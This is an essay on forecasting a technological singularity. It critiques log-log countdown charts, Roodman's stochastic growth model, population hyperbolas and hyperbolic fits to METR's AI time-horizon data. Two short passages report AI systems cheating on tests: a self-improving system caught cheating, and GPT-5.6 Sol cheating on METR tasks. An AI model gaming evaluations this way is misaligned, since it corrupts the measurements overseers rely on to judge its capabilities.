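Kelly's main example is Kurzweil's chart "Countdown to Singularity", which plots major events in the history of life and technology. The horizontal axis shows how long before the present each event happened, and the vertical axis shows the time until the next event, both on logarithmic scales. The points run down in a nearly straight line across billions of years, and viewers mentally extend the line to the corner, where events follow one another without pause.

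Kelly calls this line exponential, but an exponential is straight when only one axis is logarithmic. A straight line on two logarithmic axes means that one quantity varies as a power of the other. Here the gap between events is roughly proportional to the time before the present. This is the hyperbolic pattern, in which doubling times are proportional to the time remaining until t0. But von Foerster and colleagues estimated t0 from their data, while the person who drew the countdown chart's axis chose the present in its place.

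Much of the line follows from how the chart is built. Each point pairs an event with the next event on the list, which has also happened already, so the gap between them cannot exceed the time since the first. The gap is at most a thousand years for an event a thousand years ago, and at most ten for an event ten years ago. This limit falls to zero at the date the chart is drawn, so a chart drawn in 1200 would have shown events speeding up towards 1200.

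The ceiling alone would allow plenty of short gaps in the distant past, but the choice of events tends to remove them. Modis compiled a list of such milestones, dated in years before 2000. One entry covers the first invertebrates, vertebrates, trees, reptiles and insects, and the spread of plants onto land, at an averaged date of 430 million years ago, while the printing press and the steam engine get separate entries. From the big bang to the first cities, the gap between one milestone and the next is always between 35% and 75% of the time that was left until 2000. The milestones therefore form a fairly straight line on logarithmic axes, but the line gives almost no information about when it ends, because the exact end date makes little difference on this scale. For example, the gap between the domestication of fire and the next milestone is 38% of the time left until the year 2000, and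 37% of the time left until the year 12,000.

Extending the trend forward also shows the problem. Kurzweil's chart stopped some 30 years before Kelly wrote. When Kevin Drum, a blogger at the *Washington Monthly*, extended it to his own day, it showed the singularity happening then. Modis calculated that if the milestones followed an exponential pattern, there would have to be more of them in 2025 alone than in the entire 20th century. Much happened in AI in 2025, but it did not outweigh electricity, the aeroplane, nuclear energy, the transistor and the discovery of DNA's structure combined.

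Change may well have sped up over this period. Population and output figures, which nobody has to select for importance, show that growth did speed up for most of history. But a chart of this type would slope towards the present whether or not change had sped up, so it cannot be used to predict the date of a singularity.

### Felten, Modis and the Rapture

In a post for Princeton CITP, the computer scientist Ed Felten points out that a literal singularity would require the doubling time of machine intelligence to shrink to zero, and he knows of no theoretical reason to expect that. He also writes that Vinge took the term from mathematics, where it means an infinite growth rate. Vinge had rejected that reading in 1998, so Felten is arguing against a claim that Vinge never made. His argument is still useful because many readers do take the word to imply infinity.

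Felten goes too far when he adds that virtually nothing in the natural or human world grows super-exponentially. The AI researcher Paul Christiano objected in the comments that population growth had risen from 0.001% a year to 0.01%, then to 0.1% and then to 1%. Christiano agreed that growth rates cannot rise forever. He asked instead whether there was room for growth of 10% or 100% a year, which most people would count as a singularity. This seems the better question because observation could answer it.

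Modis objects to how later writers have used vonNeumann's remark that progress "gives the appearance of approaching" a singularity. He takes the wording as a strong hint at an illusion, and contrasts it with Kurzweil's presentation of a forecast as a fact. Modis is right that the remark contains no forecast, but the hint of illusion is harder to find. It depends on the cautious word "appearance" in someone else's summary of what von Neumann said, and the same sentence also describes what could not continue beyond the singularity.

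Modis holds that every natural exponential is the early part of an S-curve. Kurzweil replied in the same volume that he too says each technology levels off, but that a new one then takes over, so the overall trend stays exponential. Modis's curves have also produced bad forecasts. In 2005 he expected Internet use outside the United States and the European Union to level off at about a third of the population, and well over half of the people there are now online. In any case, neither an S-curve nor a chain of them reaches infinity.

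Kelly and others compare the singularity to the Rapture, the moment when, in some Christian teaching, believers rise to heaven without dying. The resemblance is close, since Kurzweil expects those who live to see the singularity to become immortal, with repaired bodies or minds moved into machines, and he expects it soon. Vinge took the comparison calmly. In his 1998 replies, he suspected that he had come to the subject hoping that logic and technology would satisfy "some kind of inner needs". He also warned that many successful ideologies, true or not, have benefited from calling something both good and inevitable. The comparison is a reason to check such forecasts more carefully, particularly when the date falls within the forecaster's lifetime, but it cannot show that they are false, because things people hope for sometimes happen.

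### What the word can and cannot do

Vinge's "opaque wall" was a good metaphor because it directed attention to a real difficulty science-fiction writers had met, which was that their most careful extrapolations ended in events they could not imagine. The metaphor gave this loss of foresight a name, and many people then started to think about what might cause it.

Hanson complained to Vinge that "unknowable" had become a mental block for many clever people, who refused to reason about anything after the singularity. Vinge partly conceded the point. He still had an intuition that superhuman minds would be beyond our understanding, but he would defend only the milder claim that progress would become less understandable than in the past. If the change came slowly, he added, speculating about it would be a matter of life and death.

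Vinge wrote in 1993 that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He based this estimate largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware. It would be just as strong without the word "singularity", because a metaphor cannot supply a date.

No one can refute a metaphor, so in 1998 Hanson tried to replace Vinge's idea with something specific enough to test. He read Vinge as saying that the rate of progress increases with the speed of the processors doing the thinking, and measured progress by the growth of world output. He found two problems with this claim. Growth had sped up enormously over a hundred thousand years while human brains ran at the same speed, and computers had become vastly faster in the 20th century without much effect on growth. Vinge more or less answered that this was not what he meant. But he also named signs that would count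 against his idea, listing failing software projects and software too weak to support further radical advances in hardware as symptoms of a future in which the singularity never comes.

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, uses the metaphor without referring to infinity. His June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity* begins, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." He finds the experience "much less weird" than one would expect, noting that there are no robots in the streets and people still die of disease, and then describes what AI will contribute. Since he predicts what lies ahead, he probably doesn't mean that nobody can foresee it. He seems to use the event horizon to mean a point of no return, which is a different property of black holes and a different claim from unpredictability or infinite growth.

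Kahn (2025), writing in *Fortune*, accepted that Altman might be right that we have passed the horizon, but thought it far from settled that the singularity would be gentle, after researchers had caught a self-improving AI system cheating on its tests. Evidence like this can bear on whether the singularity will be gentle, but it is much harder to say what would show that we had not passed the horizon. By the usual physics, a traveller who falls into a large enough black hole notices nothing special when crossing its horizon.

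## The singularity as a forecast

A forecast has to be able to fail, so it needs an event that observers could recognise, a date or interval, a probability, and some outcome that would count against it. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, is a small but complete example. It makes ten predictions about what AI would be able to do by the end of the year, two in each of five fields: game play, logistics, video, game design and mathematics. In each field, it gives one task a probability of about 80% and a harder one about 20%. One of the easier tasks is to play Pokémon, or a similar video game, at least as well as a typical ten-year-old. If the odds are right, AI should manage about four of the five easier tasks and one of the five harder ones. Success at all ten would show that the probabilities were too low, and failure at all ten that they were too high.

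In 1960, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot published an equation for world population that reaches infinity at a specific date, which they gave with an error range. They did not expect this to happen, and they gave no probability that population would keep growing as before.

### Projections that people use as forecasts

The equation is a projection rather than a forecast. The demographer Keyfitz (1984), in *The Social and Political Context of Population Forecasting*, traces the distinction to an embarrassment in the 1940s. P. K. Whelpton, who pioneered the modern method of calculating future population, had called his figures "estimates". Then the birth rate rose unexpectedly, and the official figures for future population were badly wrong. Government agencies could not stop publishing them because demand was strong, but they worried that the public would come to distrust their censuses and surveys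 as well. So they began to call the figures projections, a label that would "protect the agency from blame for the inevitable errors".

People who needed figures kept using projections as forecasts. They reasoned, sensibly, that a census bureau would not choose assumptions it thought unlikely. Keyfitz calls the arrangement a useful fiction because it protected the agencies and still gave planners their numbers. By 1982 the United Nations had largely dropped the fiction and described its middle projection as the more likely course of events. The US Census Bureau still only listed its assumptions, such as net immigration of 450,000 a year, and said nothing about using the results as forecasts.

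In *Can Knowledge Improve Forecasts?*, Keyfitz (1982) wrote that official demographers "protect themselves by calling their work projections" and leave the responsibility with the user. Yet anyone who tries to repeat the arithmetic finds the assumptions vague or missing. The agencies also publish high and low versions without giving the chance that the truth will fall between them, so users can't tell a range with a 50% chance of being right from one with a 99.9% chance. Keyfitz therefore judged projections as forecasts, and in earlier work he had compared a thousand of them with what later happened.

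The distinction between a projection and a forecast is still worth keeping. "If birth rates stay as they are, the population will double by 2050" can be correct even if birth rates then fall. To turn it into a forecast, someone has to say how likely birth rates are to stay as they are, and what will happen if they change. The blame that Keyfitz describes is fair when the people who make a projection know that others will rely on it and don't do that work.

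By his standards, the 1960 paper was a better projection than many official ones, because it printed its equation and constants so that anyone could recompute the date, but it was no better as a forecast. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot discussed the two terms in a two-page note in *Science* on 13 April 1962, "'Projections' versus 'Forecasts' in Human Population Studies", their last contribution on Umpleby's list. Within a year and a half of their article, the dispute had come to include whether they had made a projection or a forecast.

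### Scoring a curve that ends at infinity

Nobody can learn anything by scoring the forecast "World population will be infinite on 13 November 2026", despite its precise date. Every possible census gives a finite number, so any sensible forecaster assigns the event a probability of zero. The Brier score, a common scoring method, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so a perfect score is 0. Someone who expected population to triple by 2026 and someone who expected it to collapse would both have answered zero and received a perfect score. The growth formula does not help either, since it gives no value for that day.

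However, the same curve implies other claims that observers can check.

A growth curve that reaches infinity at a date can be checked before then, because it gives a size for every earlier year. The AI Futures Project has started to check *AI 2027* in this way. That scenario, published in April 2025, has AI taking over AI research and reaching superintelligence by the end of 2027. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* found that OpenAI's annual revenue had reached about $20 billion, slightly above the $18 billion in the scenario, while the company's market value was behind schedule. The length of the coding tasks that AI can complete with 80% reliability grew at 1.04 times the pace implied by the group's model of April 2025, but at only 0.66 times the pace on the graph the group had originally published, which contained an error. Because the result depends on which curve is used, a forecaster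 who wants a clear score has to choose one beforehand.

Forecasters can also replace infinity with a finite threshold. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, asks whether world output will grow by more than 30% a year at some point before 2100. Statisticians could recognise such growth if it came, and people can reasonably disagree about its probability. But a hyperbola crosses most of the dramatic thresholds shortly before the date at which it reaches infinity, so forecasters who use them must wait until near that date to test the curve.

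Checking whether growth is still accelerating provides an earlier test, because the curve requires the growth rate to keep rising. As Roodman points out, the growth rate of world population peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since halved. A forecast in 1960 that growth would be faster in the 1970s than in the 1960s would have failed by 1980, although population stayed above the level the equation predicted for more than a decade after that.

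### Roodman's distribution of dates

David Roodman's technical paper and his essay "Modeling the Human Trajectory", both from June 2020, are the most serious attempt to attach probabilities to a singularity date. He wrote them for Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that wanted to know how strange the economic future might be.

Someone who starts from present conditions would expect growth to slow. Output per person in the United States has grown at a steady 1.7% a year since 1820. Poor countries grow faster while they catch up, but they can catch up only once. Even in the UN's high projection, population growth falls from 1% a year to 0.7% by 2100. Combining these, Roodman arrives at long-run growth in world output of 2.5% a year or less. He calls this the inside view, a term from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who found that people forecast better when they also take an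 outside view, which means setting aside the details of the case and looking at what has usually happened in similar ones. Here, the outside view is based on how the growth rate has changed in the past as the economy became larger.

His main series runs from 10,000 BC to 2019. It begins with 4 million people living on $400 a year each, for a total output of $1.6 billion, and ends with an output of $73.6 trillion, all in 1990 dollars. The early figures are rough. Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, whose atlas supplied most of the ancient population estimates, wrote that "we haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often." For most of history, income per person stayed close to subsistence, so output grew mostly because the population grew.

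Earlier writers had usually drawn a smooth curve through such data. Roodman added chance. In simplified form, his model is

growth rate = sY^B + δ + random shock

where Y is world output, s and B set how strongly growth responds to size, and δ is a constant drift that allows for things such as depreciation. The shocks matter long after they happen. A plague that shrinks the economy also slows its later growth, because growth depends on size, and a lucky early invention does the opposite. The mathematics comes from finance, where economists use it to price options on shares whose value moves at random. Each run of the model is an alternative history. Among twenty runs that start in 10,000 BC, one reaches infinity by 3000 BC, while others have not done so by AD 5000.

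Roodman then looked for the values of s, B, δ and the size of the shocks that make each observation most likely, given the one before it. The best estimate of B is 0.55, so when world output doubles, its growth rate rises by nearly half. In the model, the probability of never reaching infinity, starting from the output of 2019, is about 1 in 10⁶⁹, although Roodman had hoped that adding chance would make infinity possible rather than inevitable. Half of all runs reach infinity by 2047, or by 2041 or 2060 with other selections of the data.

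The essay gives a 95% range of 16 years either side of 2047 for the median date of the singularity. Shocks spread the dates in individual runs of the model around that median, so the range does not mean that the model puts a 95% chance on a singularity between 2031 and 2063.

The model's 1 in 10⁶⁹ chance of no singularity is also not a figure to bet on, because it depends on the model having the right structure, and Roodman notes that his calculations leave out any uncertainty about this. If there is a 1% chance that growth follows some other law that never reaches infinity, then the chance of no singularity is at least 1%, and the model's figure hardly matters. All the model's results are projections with chance built in. But one commenter on Roodman's essay took it to conclude that "infinite explosion will occur before 2047 with 50% probability". Keyfitz noticed the same habit of treating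 projections as forecasts among people who use official population figures.

Unlike most people who have fitted such curves, Roodman tested whether his could predict output. For each date, he fitted the model only to earlier data, ran it forward many times, and noted where actual output fell among the results. If the model were right, the actual outputs would be spread evenly across the range of runs. Instead, output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above at least 90% of the runs, and all four observations since 1990 were in the low part of the range. The industrial revolution sped growth up more than the model predicts, and recent growth has been slower and steadier than it predicts.

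This slowness also makes the predicted date later. With data only up to 2000, the median date was 2031, and nineteen more years of data moved it to 2047. The forecast behaves more like Kelly's mirage than like a true hyperbola, which would have kept the same date.

The model also does poorly with related quantities. For world population, it gives a median date of 2175. For output per person, and for income per person in France, a proxy for the most advanced economies, the median run reaches infinity by 6600 BC. Roodman warns that the model suits total output better, because countries invest total output, not output per person. That is a fair defence, but it leaves no usable forecast for living standards, which are much of what people care about in economic growth.

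Roodman's path to 2047 can already be compared with actual world output. His simple power-law curve puts output at about $135 trillion in 2026, $500 trillion in 2037 and $30.7 quadrillion at the start of 2046. Actual output has grown by roughly 3% a year since 2019, to about $90 trillion, a third less than the curve gives for 2026. To return to the curve by 2037, the world economy would have to grow by about 17% a year. That could happen if AI transforms production, but growth in world output has not yet sped up.

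Roodman thinks that "if the patterns of long-term history continue", there will be another economic explosion, most plausibly through AI. He writes that it "wouldn't reach infinity, but it could be big". Growth could also turn into collapse. In one of his simulations, production uses up natural resources faster than sunlight renews them, and output shoots up and then falls to almost nothing. He takes the infinities as a sign that the human economy is unstable, and writes that world output "might someday spike or plunge or follow a complicated path in between".

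I find this reading more believable than the date, but it is much harder to test because almost any future except long, steady growth would fit it. The precise version of the model is testable and has done badly so far, but its author believes the other version, which could hardly be proved wrong within a lifetime.

### Dates that come from a threshold

Kurzweil based his date of 2045 on the projected price of computing power, not on a curve that reaches infinity. In *The Singularity Is Near*, he estimated that a human brain performs about 10¹⁶ calculations a second, so ten billion brains perform 10²⁶. He expected $1,000 to buy that much computing power by the mid-2040s. If the world then spent $1 trillion a year on computing, it would add capacity for 10³⁵ calculations a second every year, a billion times the capacity of all human brains together. He judged that this would be enough to transform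 human life profoundly, and he called that transformation the singularity.

The date therefore depends on a trend in the price of computing and on a choice of threshold. The trend gives no reason to choose a factor of a billion. If the computing power that a dollar buys doubles every year, a factor of a million moves the singularity to about 2035 and a factor of a trillion to about 2055. Economists could check the price of computing in 2045, but this would test only the easier part of the claim. The claim also requires that much computing to amount to that much intelligence, and Kurzweil gave no probability for this.

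Ray Kurzweil made a better forecast in 2002, when he bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a computer would pass the Turing test, by being mistaken for a human in conversation, before the end of 2029. The bet has a $20,000 stake and written rules for deciding who wins.

A recent paper with "Doomsday" in its title also gives no date for infinite growth. In *The Industrial Revolution Reconsidered*, Naudé (2026) compares economic growth since 1700 with a cancer and estimates that world output has grown by an average of 1.84% a year since 1750. This growth is exponential, with a doubling time of about 38 years. Naudé gets his dates by comparing it with limits.

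One of them uses the Doomsday Argument, which relies on probability and does not involve economic growth. If our place in the order of all human births is random, there is an even chance that at least half of all births have already happened. About 117 billion people have been born, and at today's 134 million births a year, the next 117 billion will take 873 years. Naudé concludes that humanity has a 50% chance of ending within about 900 years. This forecast specifies an event, an interval and a probability, but no one alive today could see it fail. Oddly, a falling birth rate postpones the end in this calculation. If world population shrinks to 2.9 billion by 2200 and stays there, the same method gives a date around the year 5475.

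Naudé's other limit is heat. All the energy people use ends up as heat, and if energy use keeps growing by 2.3% a year, the waste heat would bring the oceans to boiling point in about 414 years. The paper presents this as the result of 1.8% economic growth, but if energy use also grew at 1.84%, it would take over 500 years. The paper then supposes that a superintelligent AI raises economic growth to 35% a year, with energy use growing nine-tenths as fast, and arrives at 26 years. The correct figure is 30, because 26 years follows from energy use itself growing at 35%. These are projections in Keyfitz's sense. They are useful because they show how little time even a finite growth rate leaves if nothing else changes, but they do not estimate how likely such growth is.

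### Forecasts of AI progress

Roodman makes a good theoretical case for taking accelerating trends seriously, even though the dates projected from them are poorly supported. In the standard model of economic growth, which Robert Solow developed in the 1950s, growth settles at a steady rate only because Solow assumed that technology improves steadily. When a model lets societies invest in technology, as Roodman's does, output tends to explode or decay. Economists have no equally simple explanation for two centuries of steady growth in output per person. A forecast of steady growth therefore needs justification as much as a forecast of acceleration does.

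Recent AI forecasts give this some support. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* judged the median forecast for that year right or fairly close on four tests of AI ability and 20 percentage points too low on a fifth, a test of hacking skill called Cybench. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, the forecast was 40% and the result 40.7%. After a later correction, the result on another of the four, a test of simple computer tasks, was nearly 13 points above the forecast. According to the AI Futures Project, the same forecasters expected only about half the revenue that AI companies earned. The large misses were therefore all too low, as one would expect if people tend to extend recent progress in a straight line while it is speeding up.

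This is a reason to expect somewhat more of AI over the next year or two than the typical forecaster does. It is a much weaker reason to believe in a singularity date, because curves that end very differently give nearly the same results over so short a time. The four quantities in the table all start at 1 and at first grow at a rate that would triple them in a year.

| Law of growth | Size after 18 months | Singularity |
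|---|---|---|
| Hyperbolic, k = 11 | 6.0 | in 10 years |
| Hyperbolic, k = 22 | 5.5 | in 20 years |
| Exponential | 5.2 | never |
| S-curve that levels off at size 100 | 5.1 | never |

A forecast of a threefold increase over the 18 months would have been far too low in all four cases. The error would show that growth was fast, but would give almost no evidence of whether it was heading for infinity, since the highest and lowest results differ by less than a fifth.

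The forecasts are also not fully independent tests, because better AI models raise both benchmark scores and revenue, so a forecaster who underestimates the models will be wrong about both. Some of these measures also cannot keep growing. A FrontierMath score cannot exceed 100%. OpenAI's revenue of $20 billion a year is around a five-thousandth of world output, so if it tripled every year, it would equal today's world economy in about eight years. Either its growth slows long before then or world output starts growing far faster, and a year or two of fast revenue growth is consistent with both outcomes.

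Even a much longer success would not show that a forecast date is right. World population stayed ahead of the 1960 equation for more than thirty years, but the date the equation predicted was still wrong.

Forecasting the doubling time would be better than forecasting the level. On a hyperbola, the doubling time shrinks in proportion to the time left before the singularity, so over 18 months it has to fall by 15% if the singularity is ten years away and by 7.5% if it is twenty years away. If growth is exponential, it doesn't fall at all. Telling these cases apart takes precise data or a long wait, and a single surge in revenue after a successful product could easily produce a fall of 15% even if no singularity is coming.

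## How far the fitted date moves with the data and the method

A singularity date lies beyond the data, so small errors in the data can move it a long way. On a simple hyperbola, a growth rate that is 10% too high or too low shifts the date by about a tenth of the time remaining. In 1960, 67 years before the fitted date, the error would have been about seven years. In the year 800, it would have been more than 120 years. Better data would reduce this error, but the date also depends on choices that better data would not settle, such as which years to include and whether to use a curve that has to reach infinity.

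### A hundred million people in 1900

Two population figures are enough to draw a line of 1/N. If N₁ is world population in 1900 and N₂ is world population in 1960, the line reaches zero at

t0 = 1960 + 60 × N₁/(N₂ − N₁)

A hyperbola through 1.65 billion people in 1900 and 3.0 billion in 1960 reaches infinity in 2033. But nobody counted the whole world in 1900, and 1.55 billion, which is also within the range of published estimates, gives 2024. Lowering the 1900 estimate by 6% therefore moves the date nine years earlier, which is more than the 5.5 years that von Foerster, Mora and Amiot gave as their error. Changing the 1960 figure by 2% moves the 2033 date by about three years.

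Some of these errors average out when 24 estimates are used instead of two. An error shared by a whole group of estimates remains, for example if everyone who estimated ancient populations made the same wrong guess about how many people an acre could feed.

### Charlemagne's forecast

Von Foerster and colleagues wrote that Charlemagne, with the evidence available to him, could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. They said simple calculations could show this, but they did not print them.

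As shares of the time then remaining, these errors are 24% in the year 800, 26% in 1600 and 13% in 1800. The claim therefore implies that Charlemagne could have known the growth rate of world population to within about a quarter. On the 1960 equation, that rate was 0.08% a year, so he would have had to distinguish it from 0.10%. Nobody in his time had an estimate of world population, and our figures for that period are modern reconstructions.

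Most of the claim fails even with modern figures. In his 2025 refit, Yakovenko describes world population with one smooth curve before 1700 and another afterward. The table uses populations from those curves. Each straight line is drawn through the values of 1/N, where N is population, at two past dates and then extended to zero.

| Ruler | Years used | Date at which 1/N reaches zero | Distance from 2026 | Error claimed in 1960 |
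|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charlemagne | 1 and 800 | 2167 | 140 years late | 300 years |
| Elizabeth I | 1 and 1600 | 2474 | 450 years late | 110 years |
| Elizabeth I | 800 and 1600 | 2618 | 590 years late | 110 years |
| Napoleon | 1 and 1800 | 2258 | 230 years late | 30 years |
| Napoleon | 1600 and 1800 | 2069 | 40 years late | 30 years |
| Napoleon | 1700 and 1800 | 1975 | 50 years early | 30 years |

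Only Charlemagne's forecast would have been as accurate as the paper claimed, and only by luck. Elizabeth's would have used twice as much history but missed by about 300 more years. If population had followed a single hyperbola, every pair of years would give the same date. Instead, Napoleon's forecast could have fallen anywhere from 1975 to 2258, depending on how far back his fit started.

### Where the hyperbola begins

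Yakovenko explains why the fitted date depends so much on the choice of years. From 10,000 BC to about 3000 BC, world population grew roughly exponentially, doubling about every 1,900 years. After that, the growth rate gradually rose. His curve for the whole period before 1700 starts as an exponential, turns into a hyperbola, and reaches infinity in 3130. Population departed from that curve around 1693, and from then until 2000, 1/N fell about four times as steeply as before, along a line that reaches zero, meaning infinite population, in 2030. Yakovenko attributes the break to the Industrial Revolution and the large-scale use of fossil fuels.

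The same type of curve therefore gives a date of 3130 when fitted to data from before 1700 and 2030 when fitted to later data. The 1960 paper fitted one hyperbola to both periods and still got a date close to 2030, because recent data dominate the fit.

Yakovenko's 2030 also depends on how he treats the years since 2000, in which population has fallen below the hyperbola. He replaces the time remaining, τ, with √(τ² + w²), where w is 32 years, so that population peaks in 2030 instead of going to infinity. This change lowers the curve, most of all near the peak, so the underlying hyperbola has to run above the data. For 1960, the hyperbola gives about 3.5 billion people, around a sixth too many. Dates of 2040 and 2050 also fit the data up to 2000 decently, but Yakovenko rejects them because no value of w then matches the years since. His assumption about how the growth ends therefore helped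 determine the date at which the hyperbola reaches infinity. That assumption already looks doubtful, because it puts the peak at 8.23 billion people, and the world's population is now about 8.3 billion and still growing.

Ben Garfinkel, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, raised a more basic objection in 2020, that the figures for early population and output are too weak to show that growth sped up steadily. For example, population grew by 0.05% a year between AD 1 and 1000 if it rose from 190 million to 310 million, but it hardly grew if it was already 300 million in AD 1. Both starting figures are within the range of modern estimates, and whether growth appears to have been speeding up before the Middle Ages depends on which one is used.

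Yakovenko's break around 1700 fits Garfinkel's doubts better than it fits a single law for all of history. If growth changed in a few jumps, the plot of 1/N consists of several lines with different slopes, and each line, extended to zero, gives its own date until the next jump. Yakovenko's early curve also relies on reconstructed populations, so it is open to the same objection. The acceleration since 1700 is much better established than the acceleration before it, but three centuries is a short record for choosing a law.

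### Hours or percentages

Two people with identical data can get different dates, or disagree about whether there is one, if they measure the misfit between curve and data differently. A 2025 dispute about AI progress centered on how to measure this misfit.

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, estimates how long software tasks take a person and defines a model's time horizon as the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. It found that the horizon was growing exponentially. *Hyperbolic trend with upcoming singularity fits METR*, a post on the forum LessWrong, instead fitted the hyperbolic family to the same series, which then ended with OpenAI's GPT-5. It reported that even with an exponent k of 1, the mean squared error was three times smaller than for an exponential. The fitted date depended heavily on k.

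| Exponent k | Fitted singularity date | Days after the previous date |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 November 2025 | – |
| 2 | 6 May 2026 | 181 |
| 3 | 15 November 2026 | 193 |
| 4 | 29 May 2027 | 195 |
| 5 | 11 December 2027 | 196 |

By coincidence, the date for k = 3 is two days after the one in the 1960 population paper. The fit kept improving up to k = 40, but the post's author stopped at 3, explaining that exponents in physics are usually around 1 and that a higher exponent would leave too much time between the first AI able to do month-long tasks and the singularity.

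The improvement in fit up to k = 40 was a sign that something was wrong, because the hyperbola was becoming more like the exponential it was meant to outperform. The growth rate on these curves is k/τ, so when k and τ are both large, the rate barely changes over a few years and the curve is almost an exponential. Each step up in k also moved the date about 196 days later, so k = 40 would put the singularity near the end of 2046.

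Another LessWrong user, gjm, then read the code and found that the post had fitted the hyperbola to the horizons in hours, but the exponential to their logarithms. Fitting logarithms counts percentage errors, so a 20% miss matters equally for every model. Fitting hours counts absolute errors instead, so a 20% miss is 24 minutes on a two-hour horizon and two seconds on a ten-second one. Because the errors are squared, the miss on the longer horizon counts about half a million times as much. Both methods are legitimate, but the post had fitted the exponential by percentage errors and then scored it in hours, where it was bound to do badly on the latest models.

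Fitting both curves the same way reversed the result. When both were fitted in hours, the exponential's total squared error fell from 1.29 to 0.107, compared with 0.209 for the hyperbola with k = 2. When both were fitted to logarithms, the hyperbola did far worse than the exponential. The post's author agreed, added a correction at the top and wrote that there was "so far no experimental confirmation" of the idea.

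The exponential did better in this comparison, but that did not make it right. gjm found that an S-curve and a curve that grows faster than an exponential without ever reaching infinity both matched the data about equally well by eye, though they predicted very different futures.

### The METR series in late 2026

The first three dates in the table have now passed, and AI systems still have finite time horizons. METR's November 2026 update shows continued exponential progress on some abilities, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues added longer and more open-ended tasks for this update. Models did worse on tasks that call for judgement. When METR asked models to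 design new tests for AI, its staff found none of the tests useful.

The doubling time of the exponential is fairly well established. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If the horizon doubles every four months, an error that large shifts the date at which it reaches any given length by about five months. The choice of tasks affects the doubling time more. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) changed the set of tasks, and this alone cut the estimated doubling time since 2024 from 109 days to 89.

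It is much harder to tell whether the curve is bending towards infinity, because that depends on the newest models, which METR can't measure well. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, March 2026) reported a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The exponential that gjm fitted in 2025 gives about six hours for February 2026. The best estimate is about twice that forecast, but the forecast is still inside the interval.

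By June, it was also unclear what counted as a success. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on some tasks. Its horizon was 11.3 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it left those runs out, and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. Opus 4.6 had reached 12 hours less than five months earlier, so the first figure implies no progress, the second a doubling about every two months, and the third a doubling every month. METR considered none of the three figures robust, and only 5 of its 228 tasks took people 16 hours or more.

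The shape of the curve also depends on the unit. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than 2-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A model that improved at a constant pace would seem to speed up as it moved through the easier range and slow down afterwards, and a curve fitted across either change would bend even though the pace of progress was constant.

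*Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, another LessWrong post, deliberately uses a different measure. METR uses the same success rate for tasks of every length, while the post compares AI with people, who also fail more often on longer tasks. It argues that growth is probably exponential on METR's measure but hyperbolic on the human-relative one. Even if that is right, nothing dramatic would have to happen on the date the curve reaches infinity, because an AI that only matched people's reliability at every task length would have an infinite horizon on this measure.

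*AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially* (2026), a position paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, fits an S-curve to METR's data and reaches the opposite conclusion, that the steepest point has already passed. The fit minimises squared errors in the horizons themselves rather than in their logarithms, so a few recent models dominate the result, as they did in the hyperbolic fit of 2025. The paper appeared on 4 February 2026. By early March, METR's best estimate for the longest horizon had risen from about five hours to 12, a larger gain than in all previous years combined. The interval around that estimate is too wide for this to refute the S-curve, but one would not expect such a gain just after the steepest point.

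A better way to choose between curves is to test them on data that wasn't used to fit them. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* tested several curves this way, including a straight line and a hyperbola, on four measures of AI ability. Three of the four showed strong evidence of acceleration, including the logarithm of METR's horizon. Epoch AI attributes the acceleration to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. This is good evidence that progress has sped up, but a single new technique could have caused it, and would produce a faster exponential, which doesn't reach infinity at any finite date.

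### When the best date is the edge of the search

Some data contain no information about a singularity date, but a computer told to find one will still return an answer. Pedersen's post *The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday* is unusually open about this. It fits

y = k/(t0 − t) + c

to five measures of AI progress: scores on a general-knowledge test called MMLU, the amount of AI output a dollar buys, the time between major releases, the share of code that the assistant Copilot writes, and the number of papers that mention "emergent" behaviour. Each measure has its own k and c, and all five share the date t0. Pedersen tried many values of t0 and looked for the best.

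When Pedersen minimised the total error of all five series together, the best date was always the latest one the computer could try. A search that stopped in 2100 would put the singularity in 2100, and one that stopped in 3000 would put it in 3000. This happens because a hyperbola whose singularity is far away looks like a straight line. If a straight line and a hyperbola are both drawn from the first point to the last of five years of data, the line has covered half the rise by the halfway point. The hyperbola has covered only a third if its singularity is ten years after the start, 48.7% if it is 100 years after, and 49.9% if it is 1,000 years after. In noisy data, those last two are indistinguishable from each other and from the line, so if the data are roughly straight, the fitted date moves towards infinity.

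Pedersen therefore treated each series separately and accepted a date only if the fit was better there than at both earlier and later dates. Only the count of "emergent" papers met this condition, with a date in 2034. Removing that series moved the shared date back to the edge of the search range, while removing any other series changed nothing. When a reader pointed out that three of the test scores were wrong, Pedersen corrected them, and the date stayed the same to the millisecond. The Copilot series had only two points, which a curve with two adjustable constants always fits perfectly.

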